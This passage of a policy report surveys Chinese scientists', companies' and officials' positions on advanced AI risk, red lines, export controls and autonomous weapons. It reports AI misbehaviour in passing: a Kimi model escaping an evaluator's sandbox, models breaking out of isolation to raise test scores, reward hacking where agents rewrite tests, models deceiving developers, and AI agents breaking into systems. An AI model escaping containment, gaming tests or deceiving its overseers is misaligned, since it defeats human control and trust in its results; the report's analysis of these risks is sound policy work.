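| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Tang Jie, Huang Tiejun, Zhan Xianyuan, Liang Zheng |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | A conditional prohibition | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |
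| April 2026 | IDAIS, London | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |

The Beijing Academy of AI, which Zhang HongJiang and Huang Tiejun have both chaired, published the 2019 principles with several universities and institutes. The principles were an early mention of superintelligence, but called only for research and planning. By the Ditchley meeting in 2023, Yao and the others were writing that AI may pose an existential risk "in the coming decades", and wanted governments to act.

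Wei Kai, who runs CAICT's AI institute, signed the Shanghai statement, which held that some AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' control. Four months later CAICT published its low ranking for loss of control of AGI. Wei could consistently believe both, since misbehaviour by current models differs from the escape of a future AGI. But even after he signed, his institute did not treat the larger danger as urgent.

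Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai meeting but is not on the list of signatories. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) names him, Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin as members of the steering committee of an international agenda for safety research. All four took part in their individual capacities.

The London statement shifted the subject to AI-driven attacks and mentioned loss of control only as one of the risks still ahead. The signatories predicted that people with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed. Governments that disagree about superintelligence may find it easier to cooperate against criminals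 and terrorists, but an agreement on hackers would not establish when a laboratory should stop training a model.

### Registration, red lines and prohibition

Registration, red lines and prohibition would have very different effects on a Chinese company planning to train a model far more capable than any existing one.

Under a registration rule, a company has to tell the government about its model but can go ahead with it. The Ditchley signatories wanted mandatory registration for creating, selling or using any model above a certain capability, including open-source copies. *AI could soon be beyond our control* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), a press account, reports that the Venice signatories wanted an international body to make sure that states adopt registration too. China's existing filing system would not provide this kind of registration, because it exempts models that stay inside the laboratory.

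A red line lets a company train a model as long as the model does not have certain abilities. The Beijing statement would forbid AI that can copy or improve itself without human help, seek power, deceive its creators, help to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which prints the Venice statement, calls for developers to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross such lines. The Ditchley signatories wanted any system that does cross one to be terminated immediately, "including all copies".

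That last demand is nearly impossible to meet for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. The scientists disagree about what this means for open models. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who signed three of the IDAIS statements, argued in February 2025 that open models may be easier to misuse but their transparency helps people find problems. She was answering Bengio, who had signed two of those statements with her. The London signatories came closer to Bengio's view, calling open-weight releases irreversible and asking for delays when a model has dangerous cyber abilities.

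The scientists' own statements indicate that developers may already have crossed some of the red lines. The London statement describes frontier systems that can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Two years earlier, the Beijing signatories had wanted to forbid AI that conducts cyberattacks. The London signatories asked for testing before release, delays and identity checks on users, but not for those systems to be shut down. This suggests that people tend to abandon a red line that has no enforcer once a useful product has crossed it.

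A prohibition would stop the company's project if its aim was superintelligence, however well the model behaved in tests. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the October 2025 text, which would keep the ban in place until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Signing a statement on red lines therefore does not commit anyone to a prohibition. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as signatories of the call for a prohibition. Russell, who also signed, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures, which may explain why a scientist who trains AI engineers could support it.

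### What surveys can and cannot tell

Signatures cannot show what most Chinese researchers believe, because nobody publishes a list of those who declined to sign. Surveys avoid that problem, but the best-known ones cover other topics.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The median estimate for a 50% chance of this was 28 years among respondents with a first degree from a Chinese university and 76 years among those with an American one. The comparison does not show whether the Chinese-educated respondents were hopeful or afraid. Many of them may also have been working abroad, and they answered years before ChatGPT was released.

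Public opinion in China is favourable to AI in general. In the *Ipsos AI Monitor 2024*, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole. The question was also about AI products and services, so the answers don't show what respondents think about superintelligence.

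The October 2025 call makes public consent a condition for lifting the ban, so public opinion on superintelligence matters. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call, published a poll with it in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The poll covered only the United States, so it cannot show whether people in China would consent, or how anyone would measure consent in a country where censors limit public debate.

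### How CnAISDA came about

The scientists who warn about superintelligence have had one clear institutional success, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and some Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. Several said so on a panel at a Beijing conference in June 2024, according to Singer and colleagues. The next month, the Third Plenum's resolution on AI safety encouraged them further.

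Several groups then seem to have competed for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared claiming to represent the Chinese institute. Zeng announced his own safety network in June 2024, and in September he showed a UN audience a slide about a national one. The government did not choose a single group. CnAISDA, a network that includes most of the main candidates, launched in Paris in February 2025, though MIRI dates its founding to June 2025.

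The network's leaders include Yao, Xue and Zeng. Fu Ying is not listed on its website but has promoted it in public. The members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, and the network uses a Tsinghua address and telephone number. Singer and colleagues were most surprised to find the China Center for Information Industry Development, an industry ministry body with little history in AI safety. They thought it might handle administration or be there to speak for economic development.

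CnAISDA can represent Chinese experts abroad and advise the government at home. In mid-2025 it had no visible staff, research team or budget of its own, while the British institute had over 100 staff and about £50 million a year. Some members test models, but the network itself does not, and it cannot require companies to hand them over. Fu Ying said CnAISDA had government support, though it is unclear which ministry gave it.

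The English version of the document that CnAISDA presented in Paris calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning (预警) of such systems. The difference matters because a threshold defines when a developer should act, whereas a warning may leave that open. This could be a loose translation, but foreign safety institutes will mostly read the English.

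### Are these signals promising?

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects statements by Chinese officials and experts as evidence that they want to coordinate on AI. MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Many Americans object that a halt would be pointless because China would never join, so MIRI has a strong interest in showing that China might.

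The best support for its case is that the scientists can reach the leadership. Zheng Nanning, an AI expert, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. Three months later he warned that AI which keeps improving itself could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's Shanghai conference. In July 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", which DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech described as his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. The experts had used this language for years before Xi did, and it is reasonable to think they helped put it in his speech.

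But much of MIRI's evidence comes from the same few people. It quotes Yao, Zeng and Xue, and counts the founding of CnAISDA, which they lead, as a separate signal. Yao signed all five IDAIS statements as well as the call for a prohibition. These repeated signatures show that Yao is worried, but they are little evidence of what the thousands of Chinese researchers and officials who have signed nothing think. Singer and colleagues, who are sympathetic to CnAISDA, describe its view as a minority position in Chinese AI policy. They suspect that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to be represented in international discussions.

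Xi may also mean something different by control than AI safety researchers do. DigiChina's contributors found it unclear whether China's leaders share the safety community's worry about alignment. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before Xi's speech, treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power. A government could pursue that by keeping officials in charge of decisions, without testing whether a model resists shutdown. But Xi also distinguished risks inherent in AI from secondary ones, and by inherent risks he may have meant flaws in the models themselves.

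MIRI's evidence refutes the claim that nobody in China takes the danger seriously, and it shows that American scientists and officials would have well-connected people to talk to. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing would accept a halt. Registration of powerful models before training would probably be the easiest of the scientists' requests for the government to grant, because the CAC could extend its filing system and would gain information by doing so. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin called for registration at Ditchley almost three years ago, but the CAC has not introduced it.

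## What do Chinese AI companies say and do about advanced AI?

If superintelligence were prohibited, a small number of companies would have to comply. In China they include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, ByteDance and Zhipu AI, which calls itself Z.AI abroad. All five are working towards some form of AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has named superintelligence as the goal. Their safety promises are less specific than their stated goals, although in 2026 several of them began to limit how much their models could help hackers.

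### What the companies are aiming for

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said at the company's cloud computing conference in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and would be only the beginning, with superintelligence as the final goal. He described three stages in which AI first learns from humans, then assists them by using tools and acting on its own, and finally surpasses them by improving itself.

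Alibaba sells computing power, so Wu had a commercial reason to tell customers they would need much more of it. But the company's later plans are consistent with his speech. In September 2026 it announced models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The largest Chinese models now have 2 to 3 trillion.

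DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. He thought it might take two, five or ten years, but expected it within people's lifetimes. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, warned at a conference in November 2025 that AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years, and said that technology companies would then have to defend society.

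Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, set three milestones on the way to AGI: handling very long texts, modelling the world through images and sound as well as words, and continual self-improvement without human input. TC260 treats such self-improvement as a reason for vigilance. Zhipu's slogan is about making machines think like humans, and ByteDance started a long-term AGI research programme, Seed Edge, in early 2025.

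"AGI" can also describe a much more modest goal. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at that year's Shanghai conference in which people from Chinese laboratories defined AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several. A company with that goal may only be planning to build very good office software. Wu's third stage is harder to explain this way because he was describing AI that improves itself beyond human ability.

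### What they have promised

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and Concordia AI counts three Chinese signatories in all. Each company promised to assess its models for severe risks, to publish the thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model it could not keep below those thresholds. Companies were supposed to publish these policies by the Paris summit in February 2025. Later that year METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, compared 12 published policies, none of them from a Chinese company.

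More Chinese companies have joined a domestic pledge on *anquan*, the AI Safety Commitments, which the AI Industry Alliance launched in December 2024. The Alliance is an industry body that works closely with CAICT. The 17 signatories include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Baidu and Huawei. They agreed to fund safety teams, test their models (partly by having people attack them), protect data, secure their hardware and software, allow outside oversight, and study the safety of the most advanced AI, especially agents and robots. CAICT asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and what test data they used. It pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as examples.

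Neither pledge is legally binding. They differ mainly in what happens after a bad test result. For example, a new model might be able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. Under the Chinese commitments, the company should have a team and a test that can discover this. Under the Seoul commitments, it should also have decided beforehand whether the danger is tolerable, and it must hold the model back if the danger is intolerable and no safeguard works.

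The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework sets thresholds, which the industry pledge does not. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published it in July 2025, building on Zhou Bowen's idea of red and yellow lines. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model with routine monitoring. Between the lines, the model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Past the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

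The laboratory's first tests under the framework found that no recent model had crossed a red line. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuading and manipulating people, and the testers could not rule out the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. No model had reached the yellow line for cyberattacks, but a year later these had become the companies' most urgent safety problem. The framework is the most exact Chinese statement of when a developer should stop, but it was written by a state-backed laboratory and a research organisation, and no company has to follow it.

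### How outsiders test the models

According to a summary in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that Chinese rules for the most advanced AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". CNA reported that China has also not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated. Testing by outsiders is therefore the main check on what companies say about their own models.

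Companies volunteer for CAICT's evaluations. In 2026 they registered for tests planned for June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicise the results. Besides chatbots, CAICT has separate assessments for coding models, AI smartphones and the platforms on which developers build models.

CAICT tested 15 coding models in July 2025 and rated the risk as controllable for one, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. It anonymises most of its results, so customers often cannot tell which models to avoid, and companies have little to fear from a bad result that nobody can connect with them.

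Some results show that models that reason at length before answering create new problems. CAICT and Ant Group found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. Peking University researchers found that the harmless prompt "the distance between two paths in a tree" could make R1 reason without stopping. An attacker could presumably use such prompts to tie up a provider's computers.

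In February 2026 CAICT added a frontier safety section to its benchmark. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the section covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Three months earlier, CAICT had given loss of control of AGI a fairly low priority, so the new tests are a real change. However, the benchmark does not require companies to withdraw models that fail.

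*10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* introduces Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, without waiting for the companies to volunteer. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. For each risk, Concordia AI tests what a model can do and how safely it behaves, then combines the scores into a risk index. A model that becomes more capable therefore gets a worse index unless its safety also improves.

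In May, AI Safety in China announced that the platform's first report of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. The two can diverge because training a model to refuse dangerous requests can reduce misuse but does little to stop the model from deceiving its developer during a permitted task.

Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform on 19 July and reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may have changed the tests, which could explain some of the rise. The platform also covers American companies, so these results do not show that Chinese models are more dangerous than American ones.

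### What the companies did in 2026

Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. It carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that some of the flaws were in widely used VMware and Apache software and in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Zhipu also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs.

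The delay gives defenders time to fix the flaws that Zhipu has already found. It helps less with flaws Zhipu has not found, because attackers can use the published model to look for them. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people modify GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

Moonshot tried to make its model less useful to attackers. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and from the simulated tasks used to train it. Its stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%. Nobody outside the company has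 verified these results.

If the figures are right, the precautions doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than the model it replaced. Colville noted in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that a Moonshot model had come within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark, even after Moonshot removed the data. General coding skill, which Moonshot had deliberately kept, probably gives a model much of what it needs to attack software.

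In August, the earlier Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*. Ding and Anderson add that it did not try to break into other companies' websites. Weakening a model's hacking skills would reduce the damage it could do after an escape, but would not address why it left the sandbox.

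Other companies took similar steps. Tencent cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that the cyber abilities of models, "and soon the bio ability", would become strong enough to do real harm. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights. Safety may not have been the reason, since leaders of other laboratories had told Graylin in July that Alibaba kept some models closed for business reasons.

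DeepSeek's best-known safety work in 2026 is on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a coding agent might rewrite a test so that its faulty program passes. In October, AI Safety in China covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking in agents, and The Korea Times reported that a recent DeepSeek paper co-written by Liang calls agent behaviour "untrustworthy". The work is directly relevant to loss of control, because some of the models in TC260's list of examples broke out of isolation to raise their test scores. DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to do it, since few customers would pay for an agent that fakes its results.

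ByteDance has reportedly created a department for AI data and safety at the same level as Douyin, its Chinese video app. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) says that Wang Yinglei, who used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, runs it. The department grew out of a data team, and its reported work is finding, cleaning, generating and checking training data. Its rank could give safety staff more influence inside the company, but none of the reported work concerns loss of control.

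Most of this activity addresses misuse, especially hacking. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Several people told him that American limits on chip sales make safety worse, because a laboratory with too little computing power will test less thoroughly. That is plausible, but companies that want the chips have an incentive to say so, and Zhipu and Moonshot took precautions under the same limits.

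### Should companies publish the weights?

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot have built their reputations abroad on open-weight models. Liang told 36Kr that the reasons for publishing were more cultural than commercial, and that secrecy could hold off competitors only for a while. The commercial case for publishing has since grown stronger. Graylin reports that text and assistant services earn little in China, so labs increasingly depend on customers abroad. Open weights let those customers run a model on their own machines, which gives them more control over their data and costs.

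Open releases benefit the Chinese state too. Graham Webster argued in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that they have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may improve its users' opinion of China. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that they widen the market for Chinese AI chips and spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) expected widespread adoption to change which countries depend on whose technology. Xi endorsed open-source AI at the Shanghai conference in July 2026.

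Supporters also argue that openness makes AI safer, because anyone can inspect a published model and defenders can adapt it. Their best example is Hugging Face, which used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after American models declined to help. Inspection has limits, however, because companies that publish weights usually keep the training data and code to themselves, and people cannot tell from the weights alone why a model behaves as it does.

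The argument against publishing a model is that its release can't be undone, which the London signatories also stressed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users can get around a published model's safeguards by training it further. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can still watch for abuse, block a user or repair a safeguard. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had already used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

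Chinese experts share some of this concern. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing worry about the abuse of open-source models in the second edition of TC260's framework. Alibaba, which had published many such models, was one of the framework's contributors.

Moonshot has promised not to extend the "absolute frontier", but that frontier includes American models that their developers keep from the public. Anthropic, for instance, gives only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. An open model could be somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview and still be the best hacking tool that a criminal can run without anyone watching. A better standard for Moonshot would be how much its model adds to the tools that attackers can already get.

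Officials seem to have accepted these risks until autumn 2026. Webster infers that they did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptably dangerous. The Jamestown Foundation expected a system of "tiered governance" (分级管理), which would put stricter conditions on riskier models.

### The export controls of autumn 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies that China bans or restricts from export. Comments were due by 15 November, and the list was still a draft on 20 November, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). With immediate effect and until the list is final, exporters must register with the commerce ministry before they transfer any of the 40 technologies abroad.

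The draft would ban exports of AI that writes malicious code, evades defences and could attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government systems. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists escaping from sandboxes and self-replication among the abilities the draft covers. It would also bar companies from exporting models trained on the state's most sensitive data, or high-performance agents used in defence and similar settings.

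The most capable general models would need an export licence. Under the draft, a model falls into this class if it meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a major public leaderboard.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model met the first test, since the largest had used about a fifth of the computing power it requires. Four met the second, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The third is the vaguest because a leaderboard can rank models by performance, number of users or even safety, so a company could need a licence for a model that ranks highly on safety alone.

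What a company has to do also depends on how it offers the model abroad:

| What the company does with a covered model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through a website, app or online service | No licence |
| Runs it on its own servers abroad | Counts as an export, but could get an automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Licenses unpublished weights to a foreign company | Ordinary export licence |
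| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

A commerce ministry spokesperson said the controls would prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This aim fits the ban on malicious code, which depends on what a system can do. It fits the licensing tests less well, since parameter count measures a model's size, not its danger. ChinaTalk puts the controls on frontier models among those that seem mainly intended to protect intellectual property, and the controls probably serve both purposes.

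The draft rules would still allow open-weight releases. The commerce ministry suggested that companies could report a release and go ahead immediately, but Colville notes that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. The rules may also affect software other than models. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system that makes models run faster, and Colville could not tell whether the final rules would require a licence for it.

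The exemption for public technology also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, by 4 November. Other companies may become more cautious, and Ding and Anderson connect the recent cuts in hacking ability with the proposed ban. However, the announcement is very unlikely to have led Moonshot to filter its training data, because the company unveiled the finished model only eight days later. Companies may have known about the proposal in advance, since the press had reported in July that officials were discussing such limits with them.

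If the ban on dangerous cyber tools becomes final, China will have a binding limit based on what an AI system can do, which its official statements on human control have never provided. The limit would apply only to exports, so a laboratory could still build and test such a system in China, where an escape would be just as dangerous. The commerce ministry would also be able to delay or refuse the release of open-weight models. It has not yet explained what a company must submit to get an automatic licence. If it required safety test results, the licence would be a check on the model as well as a record of its export.

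## Which autonomous weapons does China say should be banned?

In a 2022 paper, China asked other governments to consider banning autonomous weapons that have five traits at once. One of the five is that nobody can stop the weapon after it starts, so the ban would not cover a weapon with a working off switch. The paper is the most detailed of those China has submitted to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2016.

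### From 2016 to 2021

In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (December 2016), China doubted that lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) could obey international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It doubted that they could tell soldiers from civilians (distinction) and was sure that they could not weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage (proportionality). It also warned that LAWS would make wars cheaper and therefore more frequent. Governments can review new weapons for legality before using them, but China thought these reviews couldn't solve the problem because they vary from state to state and bind nobody.

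China therefore supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS, like the CCW's Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. That 1995 protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not their development or production.

In 2016, China wanted governments to first agree on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but it did not offer one itself. It rejected the terms "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as too vague to describe what people must do.

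China offered its own definition of LAWS in an April 2018 paper to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that discusses these weapons. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) quotes the paper, which uses the five traits to describe LAWS as a whole. China had also dropped its call for a protocol, but on 13 April, days later, its delegation told the GGE that it wanted to negotiate one banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) welcomed this and added China to its list of countries calling for a ban, which grew from 22 to 26 that week. When the campaign asked for details, the delegation stressed that the ban was "limited to use only".

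Under a ban on use, a country can design the weapon, build thousands and train soldiers to launch them, and it breaks the rule only when it uses one in war. A practical argument for banning only use is that much of the software in an autonomous weapon also has civilian uses, so inspectors would struggle to tell forbidden research from permitted research, while an attack at least leaves evidence. But each side would know that its rivals might have the weapon ready, which is a strong reason to keep building it. China had another motive, since it objected in the 2018 paper to any assumptions that might "impede the development of AI technology".

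China's next paper, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), covers military AI in general and doesn't include a ban or the five traits. The ministry wrote that weapons must be under human control, that governments must try to ensure people can suspend them at any time, and that humans bear final responsibility. This time it addressed development, but only by asking for "self-restraint". Li Song, the arms control ambassador who presented the paper, directed that request at "great powers" in particular, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*.

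*The PRC considers military AI ethics* repeats an earlier judgement that documents like this are "more aspirational than actionable". The judgement is fair because nobody could prove that a government had failed to restrain itself. Still, China reused two of the document's ideas a year later: that people should be able to suspend a weapon at any time, and that riskier weapons need stricter rules.

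### What the 2022 working paper proposes

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) limited the discussion to weapons that kill, or "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload". China argued that the CCW was never meant to prohibit all conventional weapons, and that a broader discussion would make agreement harder. It saw no humanitarian concern in autonomy outside the "killing chain", the steps that lead from finding a target to attacking it, and gave reconnaissance drones as an example. But two paragraphs later it counted observation as the first link in that chain, so it is unclear whether a drone that finds people for another weapon to kill is part of the chain.

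China then suggested sorting autonomous weapons into two categories, "unacceptable" and "acceptable", and banning the first while regulating the second. An unacceptable weapon has these traits:

- lethality, meaning enough explosive charge, and the means, to kill;
- autonomy, meaning that no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task;
- impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started;
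- indiscriminate killing, meaning that it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets";
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities beyond what people expect.

An acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. It must also comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution (taking feasible steps to spare civilians). In 2016 China had written that LAWS could not make proportionate decisions. The two papers are consistent if a person makes those decisions for an acceptable weapon, but China did not say this explicitly.

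In 2018 China used the five traits to define LAWS, which put any weapon that lacked one of them outside the discussion altogether. In 2022 it used them to define only the weapons to be banned, and accepted that other autonomous weapons need some regulation. It also stopped saying that the ban should cover only use, and wrote of an instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems". This may not mean that China accepts a ban on development, since it again named the blinding laser protocol as its model.

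China has kept to this position since. In a November 2025 working paper, it cited its earlier position papers as contributions to the GGE. In October 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the UN that governments should agree on how to characterise LAWS, and on the scope of regulation, before they negotiate a binding instrument.

### Why each added trait shrinks the ban

The five traits are cumulative. In logical notation, where ∧ means "and", a weapon x is unacceptable under this condition:

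unacceptable(x) ⇔ lethal(x) ∧ autonomous(x) ∧ unstoppable(x) ∧ indiscriminate(x) ∧ evolving(x)

The ban would cover only weapons that have all five traits, so each added trait can make the banned class smaller but not larger. If each trait applied to half of all possible designs, independently of the others, only 1 in 32 designs would have all five. The real proportions are unknown, and the traits are surely related, but the banned class can't be larger than the set of designs with the rarest trait. An engineer could avoid the ban by removing any one trait, and adding a stop command is probably the easiest way to do that.

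The paper's wording allows a slightly broader reading of the ban. China wrote that weapons with all five traits "clearly" carry great humanitarian risks, which doesn't strictly mean that a weapon with four is acceptable. It also introduced the traits with the words "include but not limited to", but if a weapon must have every trait to be banned, adding a sixth would narrow the ban further. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), treats all five as required and reports that China did not change the threshold through the GGE's 2025 sessions.

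Some of the traits exclude far more weapons than others, and lethality excludes few. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that even a hammer can kill and that designers can rarely rule lethality out, so it is more accurate to ask whether they intended a weapon to be lethal. China's requirement of a payload sufficient to kill is close to that test, but a missile built to destroy a radar would also meet it, because it carries enough explosive to kill the crew.

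The autonomy trait in China's definition excludes many weapons. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), the most commonly cited definition is the US Department of Defense's, which covers weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator might launch a drone, watch it and be able to redirect it, while the drone chooses and attacks its own target. That drone meets the American definition but not China's, because someone has control during part of the task. Britain also used a restrictive definition, which required a system to understand "higher-level intent". *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which covers 12 definitions, criticises Britain's and describes China's as extremely narrow.

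Evolution is the hardest trait to test for because the weapon's learning must exceed human expectations. New tactics that the makers expect it to learn may not count, and before the weapon goes into service, they have no reason to report learning they don't expect. China seems to have seen this difficulty, since it asked for more specific criteria for both evolution and autonomy.

### Three weapons, two tests

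The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, wants a much wider ban. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a rule in the GGE's draft text against using LAWS when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also proposes banning the development and use of LAWS that target people. Other autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. They could not attack a civilian bus that carries troops for one day, because it may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

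Three hypothetical weapons show how much the two tests differ. The first is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. It selects enemy radars on its own, but its operator can recall it. The second is a drone swarm sent to attack soldiers in a certain area, which continues its mission after the enemy jams its data link. The third hunts armoured vehicles, has no contact with anyone after launch, and rewrites its own targeting rules as it learns.

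| Test | Loitering munition with recall | Swarm without a data link | Weapon that learns after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No, the operator keeps control | Unclear: nobody controls it now, but someone did earlier | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | No | Unclear, for the same reason | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, it looks for radars | No, it looks for soldiers | Not unless it learns to attack anything |
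| Evolution | No | No | Yes, if it goes beyond what people expect |
| Unacceptable to China? | No | No | Not unless it becomes indiscriminate |
| Acceptable to China? | Yes, if it obeys the law | No, nobody can suspend it | No, nobody can suspend it |
| Banned under the ICRC's proposals? | No, but restricted | Yes, it targets people | Yes, nobody can anticipate its effects |

The swarm and the learning weapon are neither unacceptable nor acceptable under China's definitions. China presented the two categories as a way to classify all autonomous weapons, but many would fit neither. A ban on everything that fails the test for acceptable weapons would be broad and cover both the swarm and the learning weapon, while a ban on only those weapons with all five traits would cover neither. Mako assumes the narrower ban, which fits the rest of China's paper better, since China also warned in it that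 general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence.

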